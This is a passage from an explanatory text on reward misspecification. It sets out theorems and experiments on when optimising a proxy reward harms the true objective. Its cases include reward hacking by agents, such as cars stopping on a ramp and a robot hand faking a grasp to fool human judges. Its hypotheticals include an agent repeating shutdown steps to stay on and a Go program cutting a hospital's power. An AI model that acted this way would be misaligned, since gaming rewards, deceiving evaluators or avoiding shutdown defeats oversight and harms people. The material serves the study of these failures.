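The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliable control counts for more than an uncertain chance of success. If ζ is 2, a person who could achieve any one of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, while a person with a 50% chance of achieving whichever goal she chose has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

The probabilities account for people's limited knowledge and mistakes. The encrypting box would therefore give a person almost no power, because she could not use it to achieve any goal she cared about. Heitzig and Potham also combine people's power in a way that penalises inequality, so an assistant loses more by taking power from someone who has little. In Yang and colleagues' grids, this penalty would have given the assistant a reason to free the bystander in the corner.

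Some of the earlier objections remain. A person who spends her savings or makes a binding promise still has less power afterwards. The designers also have to supply the set of possible goals and a model of how people behave, and a strong optimiser could exploit mistakes in either. Heitzig and Potham recommend maximising the measure only *softly*, so that the AI favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. They tested the idea in simple situations and suggest only that it might be safer than giving an AI a direct measure of what is good for people.

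## Theorems on maximising an imperfect reward

A designer who sees one agent exploit one reward function cannot tell whether the failure was bad luck. Several groups of researchers have therefore worked out mathematically when increasing a proxy reward must harm the true objective, when it may, and when it cannot. The answers depend on what the agent can do as well as on the reward.

### Goods that the reward leaves out

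The simplest mistake is to leave something out. Suppose a person cares about two goods, x and y, and her utility is

U = ln x + ln y

The logarithms mean that each further unit of a good is worth less to her than the one before. Resources limit the total to x + y ≤ 10. The world starts at x = 1 and y = 5, and an agent receives reward only for x:

| x | y | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
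| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the agent uses spare resources, and the person's utility U doubles. When x reaches 5, the spare resources run out, and the agent can raise x further only by taking from y. From there x can rise by less than 5 more units, but U falls towards minus infinity as y approaches 0. Someone who checked the agent only during the first stage would conclude that the reward worked well.

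Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, only some of which count towards the agent's reward. Their theorem needs four assumptions:

- Utility and the use of resources rise continuously with every attribute, and the proxy reward rises continuously with every attribute it includes.
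- The agent keeps going until the proxy reward approaches the highest value it can have.
- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a bounded set. No attribute can keep rising or falling for ever without the state becoming either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Utility then ends up below any level one cares to name, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough for that level. This holds whichever attributes the designer includes and whatever algorithm the agent uses. (The example fits if the attributes are ln x and ln y, which have no lower limit.)

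The result depends heavily on the last two assumptions. If y could not fall below 1, the agent would stop at x = 9 and y = 1, where the person is still better off than at the start. If her utility were x + y, the agent could run up a debt of 1,000 units of y without making her worse off, as long as x rose to match.

Even when an incomplete reward does harm, the harm can be limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best system has 5 of each, for a total of 20. One that maximises revenue and engagement has about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, which is a loss of less than a third. The loss is limited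 because, in this formula, losing all diversity is no worse than losing the same amount of anything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens if the person can change the reward at regular intervals. If the agent might destroy things for tiny gains in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, she can keep improving her situation by rewarding whichever attributes matter most to her at the time. In the example, she would stop the agent or start rewarding y when x reached 5. Like the debugging loop that Byrnes describes, this works only if the agent does not interfere.

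Incomplete rewards are common. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them with commercial contracts, which leave things out because a complete contract would be impossible or too expensive to write. It argues that specifying a reward perfectly is routinely impossible too. It is much less clear how often a good that the reward omits can fall without limit. A cleaning robot that gets no reward for the kitchen may neglect it, but can only make it so dirty. An agent with more actions available can usually do more damage to whatever its reward leaves out.

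### Rewards that never disagree

One can also look for a proxy that cannot do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if they rank some two available policies in opposite orders. If V₁(π) and V₂(π) are the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards, the pair is hackable when there are policies π and π′ with

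V₁(π) > V₁(π′) and V₂(π) < V₂(π′)

Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return, though the true return may stay the same.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward function gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it forms an unhackable pair with the owner's values. Any combination with more reward includes at least one more rewarded room, so it is worth at least as much to the owner even if the kitchen stays dirty. If the reward is for the attic alone, the pair is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

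Ignoring differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, and the robot gets 1 for each. This pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 to her, the pair becomes hackable, because the robot gets more reward for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 to her.

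All this assumes that the robot definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't. A *stochastic policy* chooses its actions partly by chance. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, and the robot cleans the attic with a probability of 10% and does nothing else. Its expected return is 0.1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen has a return of 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward. Allowing stochastic policies therefore makes the two rankings differ, because the first policy scores higher under the proxy and the second scores higher under the true reward.

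Skalse and colleagues prove that, when every stochastic policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking, as does potential-based shaping, but no useful simplification of the true reward meets either condition.

*Occupancy measures* help to explain why. A policy's occupancy measure, η, is a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

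η(s, a) = sum over steps t of γᵗ × (probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t)

Suppose an agent has one state and two buttons, A and B, and γ is 0.9. If it always presses A, its occupancy measure is (10, 0). If it tosses a fair coin each time to choose a button, its occupancy measure is (5, 5). The return is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward. If A earns 2 and B earns 1, always pressing A has a return of 20 and tossing the coin has a return of 15.

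The return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, and each reward function has a direction in which the return rises fastest. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can move its occupancy measure slightly in any direction the environment allows. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), a small step proportional to (1, −2) raises the first return and lowers the second.

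Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with very little randomness, does not help, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

### What a small set of policies hides

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so it allows more unhackable pairs of reward functions. If we gradually turn the direction of the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies, those policies tie and no two policies have yet changed places. The resulting reward function differs from the true one, but whenever it prefers one policy to another, the preferred policy is at least as good under the true reward.

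Skalse and colleagues prove in this way that, on a finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. In the two-button example they do lie on one line, because the two entries of each measure always add up to 10. A reward function there can only give more reward for A, more for B or the same for both, so it cannot tie two policies without tying them all.

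A designer who compares ten trained agents, or tests an agent that can do very little, is looking at a small set of policies. The reward may rank them all correctly and still fail when the set grows. For instance, the first parcel reward in the corridor looks faultless if the agent can only deliver the parcel or wait, because that excludes the lift-and-drop loop.

A correct guarantee can therefore still cover very little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition by Skalse and colleagues "particularly strict", and proves a reward unhackable relative to just two policies, the best policy under that reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is useful because it means full optimisation would not leave the designer worse off than the reference policy would. But it does not cover the policies that the agent passes through during training,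 or those that become optimal if it gains new actions.

Under this strict definition, a single disagreement makes a pair hackable, however small it is and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. A policy that did so would count as a disagreement, because it would have a low proxy return and a high true return, but it is nothing to worry about.

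A reward can be hackable and still withstand optimisation pressure, because that requires only that its near-optimal policies be acceptable. The proxy may rank acceptable policies in the wrong order without doing much harm. For example, the patched parcel reward, which counts each label once, is hackable if the customer also cares slightly about how gently the robot puts parcels down. It is still a good reward as long as the robot has no label printer.

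Planning can cause similar disagreements even if the reward is perfect. A planning agent relies on a *world model*, its predictions of what each action will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, if all stochastic policies are available, a model that does not rank policies exactly as the real world does must rank some pair of them in the opposite order, unless the model or the world gives every policy the same return. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not always prevent such reversals.

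The paper does find a limit on how far an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting one step, as a total difference in probability, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designer accepts reversals unless both the model and the real world separate the two policies by more than ε. No unacceptable reversal can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

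If ε is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 1% and 101 steps when δ is 0.01%. To plan about ten times as far, the agent needs a model a hundred times as accurate. The formula gives a worst case, and a particular model may be safe for much longer.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. People usually quote *Goodhart's law* in a later wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam results, for instance, become a worse measure of what students know if the pressure to do well leads some of them to cheat.

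Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study one version of this, in which the true return first rises and then falls while the proxy return keeps rising. They explain the turning point by the shape of the set of all possible occupancy measures. This set is a solid with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The environment bounds the set by limiting how often an agent can be in each state.

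A flat map is enough to show what happens. Suppose training starts at the point (0, 0). The proxy reward has the direction (1, 2) and the true reward the direction (−1, 3), which is 45° away. A wall runs from left to right at height 2 and ends in a corner at (4, 2). If training always takes the steepest way up the proxy, it goes straight to the wall at (1, 2), then along the wall to the corner:

| Position | Proxy return | True return |
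|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Wall, (1, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Corner, (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |

Away from the wall, every step that improves the proxy also improves the true return, because the directions of the two rewards are less than 90° apart. At the wall, the only way to increase the proxy further is to go right, which lowers the true return. If the true reward had the direction (1, 3), only 8° from the proxy, going right would instead raise the true return from 7 at the wall to 10 at the corner.

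A real problem has many more dimensions and walls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never rises from one stretch of the steepest path to the next. The path therefore turns further and further from the proxy's direction, and the true return becomes more likely to fall. This is a reason to expect Goodhart's law to appear late in optimisation.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measured how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return. Its experiments used gridworlds, cliffs, branching trees and random environments, and each proxy mixed a random true reward with another random reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked before the proxy was fully optimised and then fell. The effect was weaker for agents that discounted the future more heavily.

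The figure of 19.3% is not an estimate for rewards that people write. Designers make particular kinds of mistakes, such as rewarding progress without penalising its loss, that a random mixture doesn't reproduce. The measure also only counts a fall from an earlier peak, so it leaves out proxies that harm the true objective from the start.

The geometry suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Let ‖R‖ be the length of the proxy's direction. Training should stop before the first step for which

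(gain in proxy return) ÷ (distance moved) < ‖R‖ × sin θ

Below this threshold, the return would fall under at least one reward function within the angle θ. On the map, ‖R‖ is √5, or 2.24, and moving along the wall gains 1 unit of proxy return per unit of distance. If θ is 45°, this gain is below the threshold of 1.58, so training stops at the wall, where the true return peaks. If θ is 8°, the threshold is only 0.3, and training rightly continues to the corner.

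The rule is cautious, so it can stop training before the true return reaches its maximum. If the angle is really 8° but the designer knows only that it is below 45°, training stops at the wall with a true return of 7 instead of 10. In experiments, Karwowski and colleagues found that early stopping prevented every fall in true reward, but lost between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment.

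Its guarantee also depends on θ, and a designer who sets θ too low may get no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge the true reward, but doing this well for a racing game or a delivery robot requires already knowing a good deal about the true objective. The occupancy measure has an entry for every state-action pair, so for a video game it would be far too long to calculate exactly.

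### Rare but enormous errors

Another way of limiting optimisation is to keep the trained policy close to one that is known to behave acceptably. Developers who train language models on human ratings usually do this with a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from a reference model:

D(P‖Q) = sum over outputs x of P(x) ln (P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the trained model produces x, and Q(x) is the probability that the reference model does. The divergence is 0 if the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to outputs that the reference rarely produces. Researchers hope that the reward is reasonably accurate for anything the reference normally produces.

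In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They show that the penalty can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. A hand-written reward with a very rare bug worth a billion points would have errors of roughly this kind.

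Consider a policy that copies the reference most of the time. With probability 10/t it instead produces an output whose error is at least t, which adds at least 10 to the average error. The divergence depends on how often the reference makes such errors. In the table, the reference exceeds an error of t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case:

| Error exploited, t | How often | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
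|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the policy can get the same extra reward with almost no divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. It is then nearly identical to the reference, so its true utility is no better than the reference's, as long as the true utility has light tails. Raising the target average error from 10 to a million would not change this. With light tails, some ways of raising the average need less divergence than the one in the table, but none brings the divergence close to 0.

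A better result holds when the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility. If true utility has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. Without independence, this result can fail even if the errors average 0 at every level of true utility. Suppose true utility follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except when true utility is between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the outputs with extremely high proxy scores then come from this middle range and have large positive errors, and their average true utility approaches 0.

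Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards that two openly available reward models gave thousands of texts. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. The search therefore found no error in these models that would raise the average reward enormously at a small divergence. But it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the two models were small, so the result is weak evidence about other reward models and even weaker evidence about hand-written rewards.

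The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence are more likely to grow together during training, in which case true utility might grow too. Leo Gao and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that optimising small reward models too far lowers true quality. If those models also had light tails, quality probably fell because their errors were not independent of it.

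Capping the reward rules out enormous errors, but it can also remove information that matters. A share-trading program needs to take very large gains and losses into account, and a capped reward would prevent this. Reward clipping had the same drawback in the Atari games.

### A means that displaces the end

In the examples so far, the damage comes from an omission or a large error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small bonus for a necessary step can cause damage.

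Their example has three states. The agent is usually in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there for any length of time or move to the goal, which has a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99. The best policy therefore has an average reward of 99/102, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer rewards the intermediate state with 5 instead of −1, because the agent has to pass through it. A round trip then earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward never reaches the goal again, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

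With a goal worth 100, an intermediate reward of 1 would have the same effect as the reward of 5, because the agent prefers to stay whenever the intermediate reward is above 0.99. The harm depends on the environment as well as the reward. If the agent could leave the common state after 15 steps on average, a round trip would earn 105 in 17 steps, or 6.2 per step, and the reward of 5 would do no harm.

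The reward function in this example treats value as if it were reward. The intermediate state has high value because the goal comes next. Marklund and colleagues define the *degree of conflation* as the share of value in a mixture of reward and value. They prove that for any fixed degree, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε small enough. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because, without discounting, it gives no bonus for staying in the same place.

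The confusion can also arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices. Somebody who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike sweet food, or may love ice cream but want to stay healthy. Standard methods assume that people judge only what they see in each option, not what they expect to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do look ahead, and the program learns from unlimited comparisons of single steps, it learns each state's value instead of its reward.

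Something similar happened when Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Atari games using learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward there indefinitely, but could complete the level only once.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment includes resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A therapist rewarded for each success might keep setting one-minute exercises and never cure anyone, because a cured patient stops coming. An agent rewarded for steps towards shutting itself down might likewise keep repeating those steps and stay on.

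The proof covers only the three-state example, and real reward functions are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever a very rewarding state is hard to revisit and a useful but unpleasant state on the way to it is easy to revisit. They do not measure how common such environments are. Designers seem to confuse reward with value often. Most participants in the experiment by Booth and colleagues rewarded states for how good they seemed, which is closer to value. Goals that an agent can reach only once, such as a finishing line, are also common.

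## Experiments that strengthen the agent while the reward stays fixed

The theorems show that a proxy reward can start to do harm late in optimisation, but not how often this happens with rewards people might plausibly write. Researchers can measure how often it happens in a simulator by keeping the reward function fixed, training agents of increasing ability, and recording both the proxy reward and the true objective. The true objective must also be a formula, although the agent never receives it as a reward.

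### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents four different jobs. One agent controls the acceleration of a few automated cars among cars that drive like people. Another decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep restrictions during a COVID-19 epidemic, in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. The others give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these jobs, each with a deliberate mistake, and trained agents with larger and larger neural networks:

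| Job | True objective | Mistake in the proxy | Did the true objective fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
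| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Health cost counts too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points with smooth movement | Penalty for movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Reward for surviving with few shots | No | No |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk replaces low cost | Yes | No |

The true objective fell in five of the nine cases. Giving a quantity the wrong weight did harm in one of four cases, while leaving out a quantity or replacing one did harm in three of four. Nine proxies are too few to establish a pattern, and because the researchers built them to study reward hacking, five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

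The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the job. Because a larger network does not always make a better agent, Pan and colleagues also varied ability in three other ways:

- **Training time, in Riverraid.** Longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.
- **Precision of actions, in traffic.** When the cars could choose their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
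- **Quality of observations, in the epidemic.** More testing gave the agent a better picture of the infections. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

The Riverraid result suggests that the true number is higher than five. It came from a proxy whose penalty for movement was too small, apparently the one listed in the table as harmless because larger networks did no damage with it.

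### Cars that stop merging

In the clearest case, automated cars must merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true objective depends mainly on the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Faster cars arrive sooner, so the two seem interchangeable.

Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one automated car is on the ramp. If the automated car merges, the others slow down to 25 metres per second and it drives at 20, so the average speed is 24.8. If it stops on the ramp, the others drive at 30 and it drives at 0, which raises the average to 28.6. The 20 drivers each save about 7 seconds, but the passenger on the ramp does not arrive. Once the car has been stuck for about three minutes, the average commute is longer than if it had merged.

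Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed its traffic slightly. Agents above a certain network size stopped the cars on the ramp, so the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*. Standing still is easier than merging, so it is not obvious why only larger networks found this policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports the same failure in a separate set of training runs. The new agents started from a policy that imitated human driving and were trained with average speed as the reward, and the cars blocked the ramp again.

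Most of the nine proxies were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues ran each trained agent 30 times and found that runs with a higher proxy reward usually had a higher true reward too, even when the agent was hacking. Only average speed at the merge had a negative correlation. The correlations were even higher in the first 1% of training, so a designer who checked the agent's early runs would have been reassured. But the designer would only have been comparing runs of the same policy, and could not have learned from them how that policy compares with one the agent had yet to discover.

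### Which objective is the true one

Two of the five failures are debatable. In the epidemic, the agent with the larger network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. This behaviour counts as a failure only because the true objective included a political penalty for imposing restrictions while few people were visibly ill.

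In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged treatments from the perspective of a patient who needs the cheapest one. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. "Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking" uses the same simulator with the roles reversed, so cost is the proxy and health is the true objective. The trained agent saves money but harms the patient's health.

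The number of failures therefore depends on which formula the researchers call the true objective. The traffic failures are more convincing because few people would accept a car that never leaves the ramp.

### Where more ability helped

The second Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Both rewards still rose together as networks grew, because agents with larger networks steered better, survived much longer and earned points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without shooting.

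More training can also improve results under one reward and worsen them under another. The reward-repair researchers corrected their proxies using simulated human judgements, then trained new agents for longer than they had during the correction. The true return kept improving in the epidemic task and stayed as good or improved in the traffic task, but it eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They advise training a new agent for about as long as agents were trained during the correction. Knox and colleagues had a similar worry about driving rewards.

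Whether an agent exploits its reward can also depend on the policy it starts from. The same researchers used a gridworld in which a robot should water tomatoes but can step onto a sprinkler cell that makes every tomato look watered. The robot exploited the sprinkler when it started with random behaviour. When it started from a policy that already watered some of the tomatoes, they observed no reward hacking. In the other three simulators, agents exploited the proxies even when they started from a sensible policy.

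In these experiments, more capable agents often do worse on the true objective when they optimise a flawed reward, but greater ability makes no difference or helps when the easiest way to earn more proxy reward also serves that objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes further than the measurements support by treating it as settled that hacking gets worse as models get smarter, and it proposes a hypothesis to explain why.

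### Labelling episodes as hacking

In a broader study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) recorded proxy and true reward in 15,247 episodes across five learning algorithms and 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and gridworlds. A panel of five experts agreed on a true objective for each environment, such as completing a game or saving energy.

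Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes, and Shihab and colleagues tested six automatic detectors against their labels. Together, the detectors found 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real cases. The researchers counted each of the remaining 13,091 episodes as hacking if at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, so figures from that larger set are weak evidence about how common hacking is.

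Two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true objective. They can work in a simulator, but a designer who could measure the true objective during training would have less need of a proxy. The study also provides little evidence about turning points. If the episodes covered every combination of environment, algorithm and ten random starts, each training run had only about 20.

### Optimising against a learned reward

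The clearest curves come from experiments on language models. Their reward often comes from a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Measuring how such a reward fails would require people to judge a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. Smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

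They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The gold score, measured from a starting value of 0, followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how much is gained at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

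| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold score, R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2.5 here and corresponds to about 1,400 answers. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable for longer. More training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given divergence and had an effect similar to stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

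Making the *policy* larger did not make the problem worse. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. With only two sizes, this is limited evidence against the idea that a larger model automatically exploits a reward more.

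### What later work changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the curve's shape is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The study's smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, another case of more capacity reducing a failure.

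Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, answers have normally distributed quality, and a policy can improve on the original by at most roughly

√(2 × the smaller of K and ln M)

standard deviations, where K is the divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. (The full bound also takes into account how much the comparisons reveal about new prompts.) Beyond the point where K overtakes ln M, a designer gains nothing by allowing more divergence and risks overoptimisation.

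Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold score rose in line with √(ln M), which grows by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. Extra data therefore delays overoptimisation, but each further gain requires far more data than the last. The researchers have not yet tested the rule on human judgements or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

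Outside language models, more comparisons do not always help. In the tomato gridworld, one method in the reward-repair study learned a reward from scratch using comparisons, and its true return rose and fell as it received more of them. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was high for standing on a tomato cell, because the better runs had visited more of these cells, and so the robot stayed at one tomato forever.

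### Whether weaker agents give a warning

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A developer who keeps the same kind of reward model and the same way of optimising may therefore be able to predict a turning point from the results of weaker optimisation.

Such a prediction can fail when a larger network adopts a different strategy instead of a more extreme version of the old one. This happened in four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, where the trend among smaller networks was little help in predicting the harmful policy. The curves for language models may be smooth partly because each score is an average over many prompts, so a sudden change on one prompt would hardly show. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, a decision to stop the cars affects the whole system.

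A designer might instead try to detect bad policies by comparing a new agent's actions with those of a trusted weaker agent. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors of this kind. They measured how often each detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing would give 50%. The best result was 88.9%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

Other signs may appear earlier. In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in models that could, when probed, predict what the evaluator would accept. This ability is a warning that hacking has become possible, but a model that has it may not hack. Training models to follow instructions strengthened the ability, while their safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking.

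Training a model on a larger share of reward-hacking examples does not always make it exploit more. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) trained language models on different proportions of these examples and put them in a text game with an exploitable score. A Qwen model trained on a half-and-half mixture chose exploits in 45% of its actions, much more often than the version trained only on hacking examples, so testing only the two extremes would have missed the worst case.

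### Gold models and people

All these curves depend on a substitute for what people want. Pan and colleagues wrote formulas, Shihab and colleagues asked a panel, and Gao and colleagues used another neural network. A substitute makes thousands of measurements practical and reliably shows that a proxy can diverge from the standard it learned from, but it is less reliable for showing when a proxy diverges from what people want.

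Gao and colleagues caution that reward models tend to make similar mistakes, so a gold model may overrate the same answers as the proxy, which would make the turning point appear later than it would with human judges. They add that the language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

The people giving the judgements can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on those judgements would have scored the trick as a success, so the measured true reward would have kept rising.

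## How a simple domain keeps a bad reward harmless

In 2016, the program AlphaGo won the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. During the game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake.

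A strong search for reward had again found something nobody expected, as it did in CoastRunners, but this time people were delighted. Yet a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing gives no weight to human life, or to anything else off the board. Suppose people's true objective is

U(π) = R(π) − w × H(π)

Here R(π) is the expected reward of policy π, H(π) is the harm it does to people, and w is how much they mind that harm. The reward function sets w to 0, which is badly wrong. But no way of placing stones hurts anybody, so H is the same for every policy and the value of w doesn't affect how policies rank.

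Suppose the program's best play wins 90% of games, for an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose it can now also cut the power to the building where its opponent's computer runs, which wins every game by forfeit and raises the reward to 1. If the building is a hospital and people put the harm at 1,000, U falls from 0.8 to −999. The program gains only 0.2, but even a gain of 0.002 would have been enough for it to cut the power, because its reward function doesn't count the harm.

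### Six conditions

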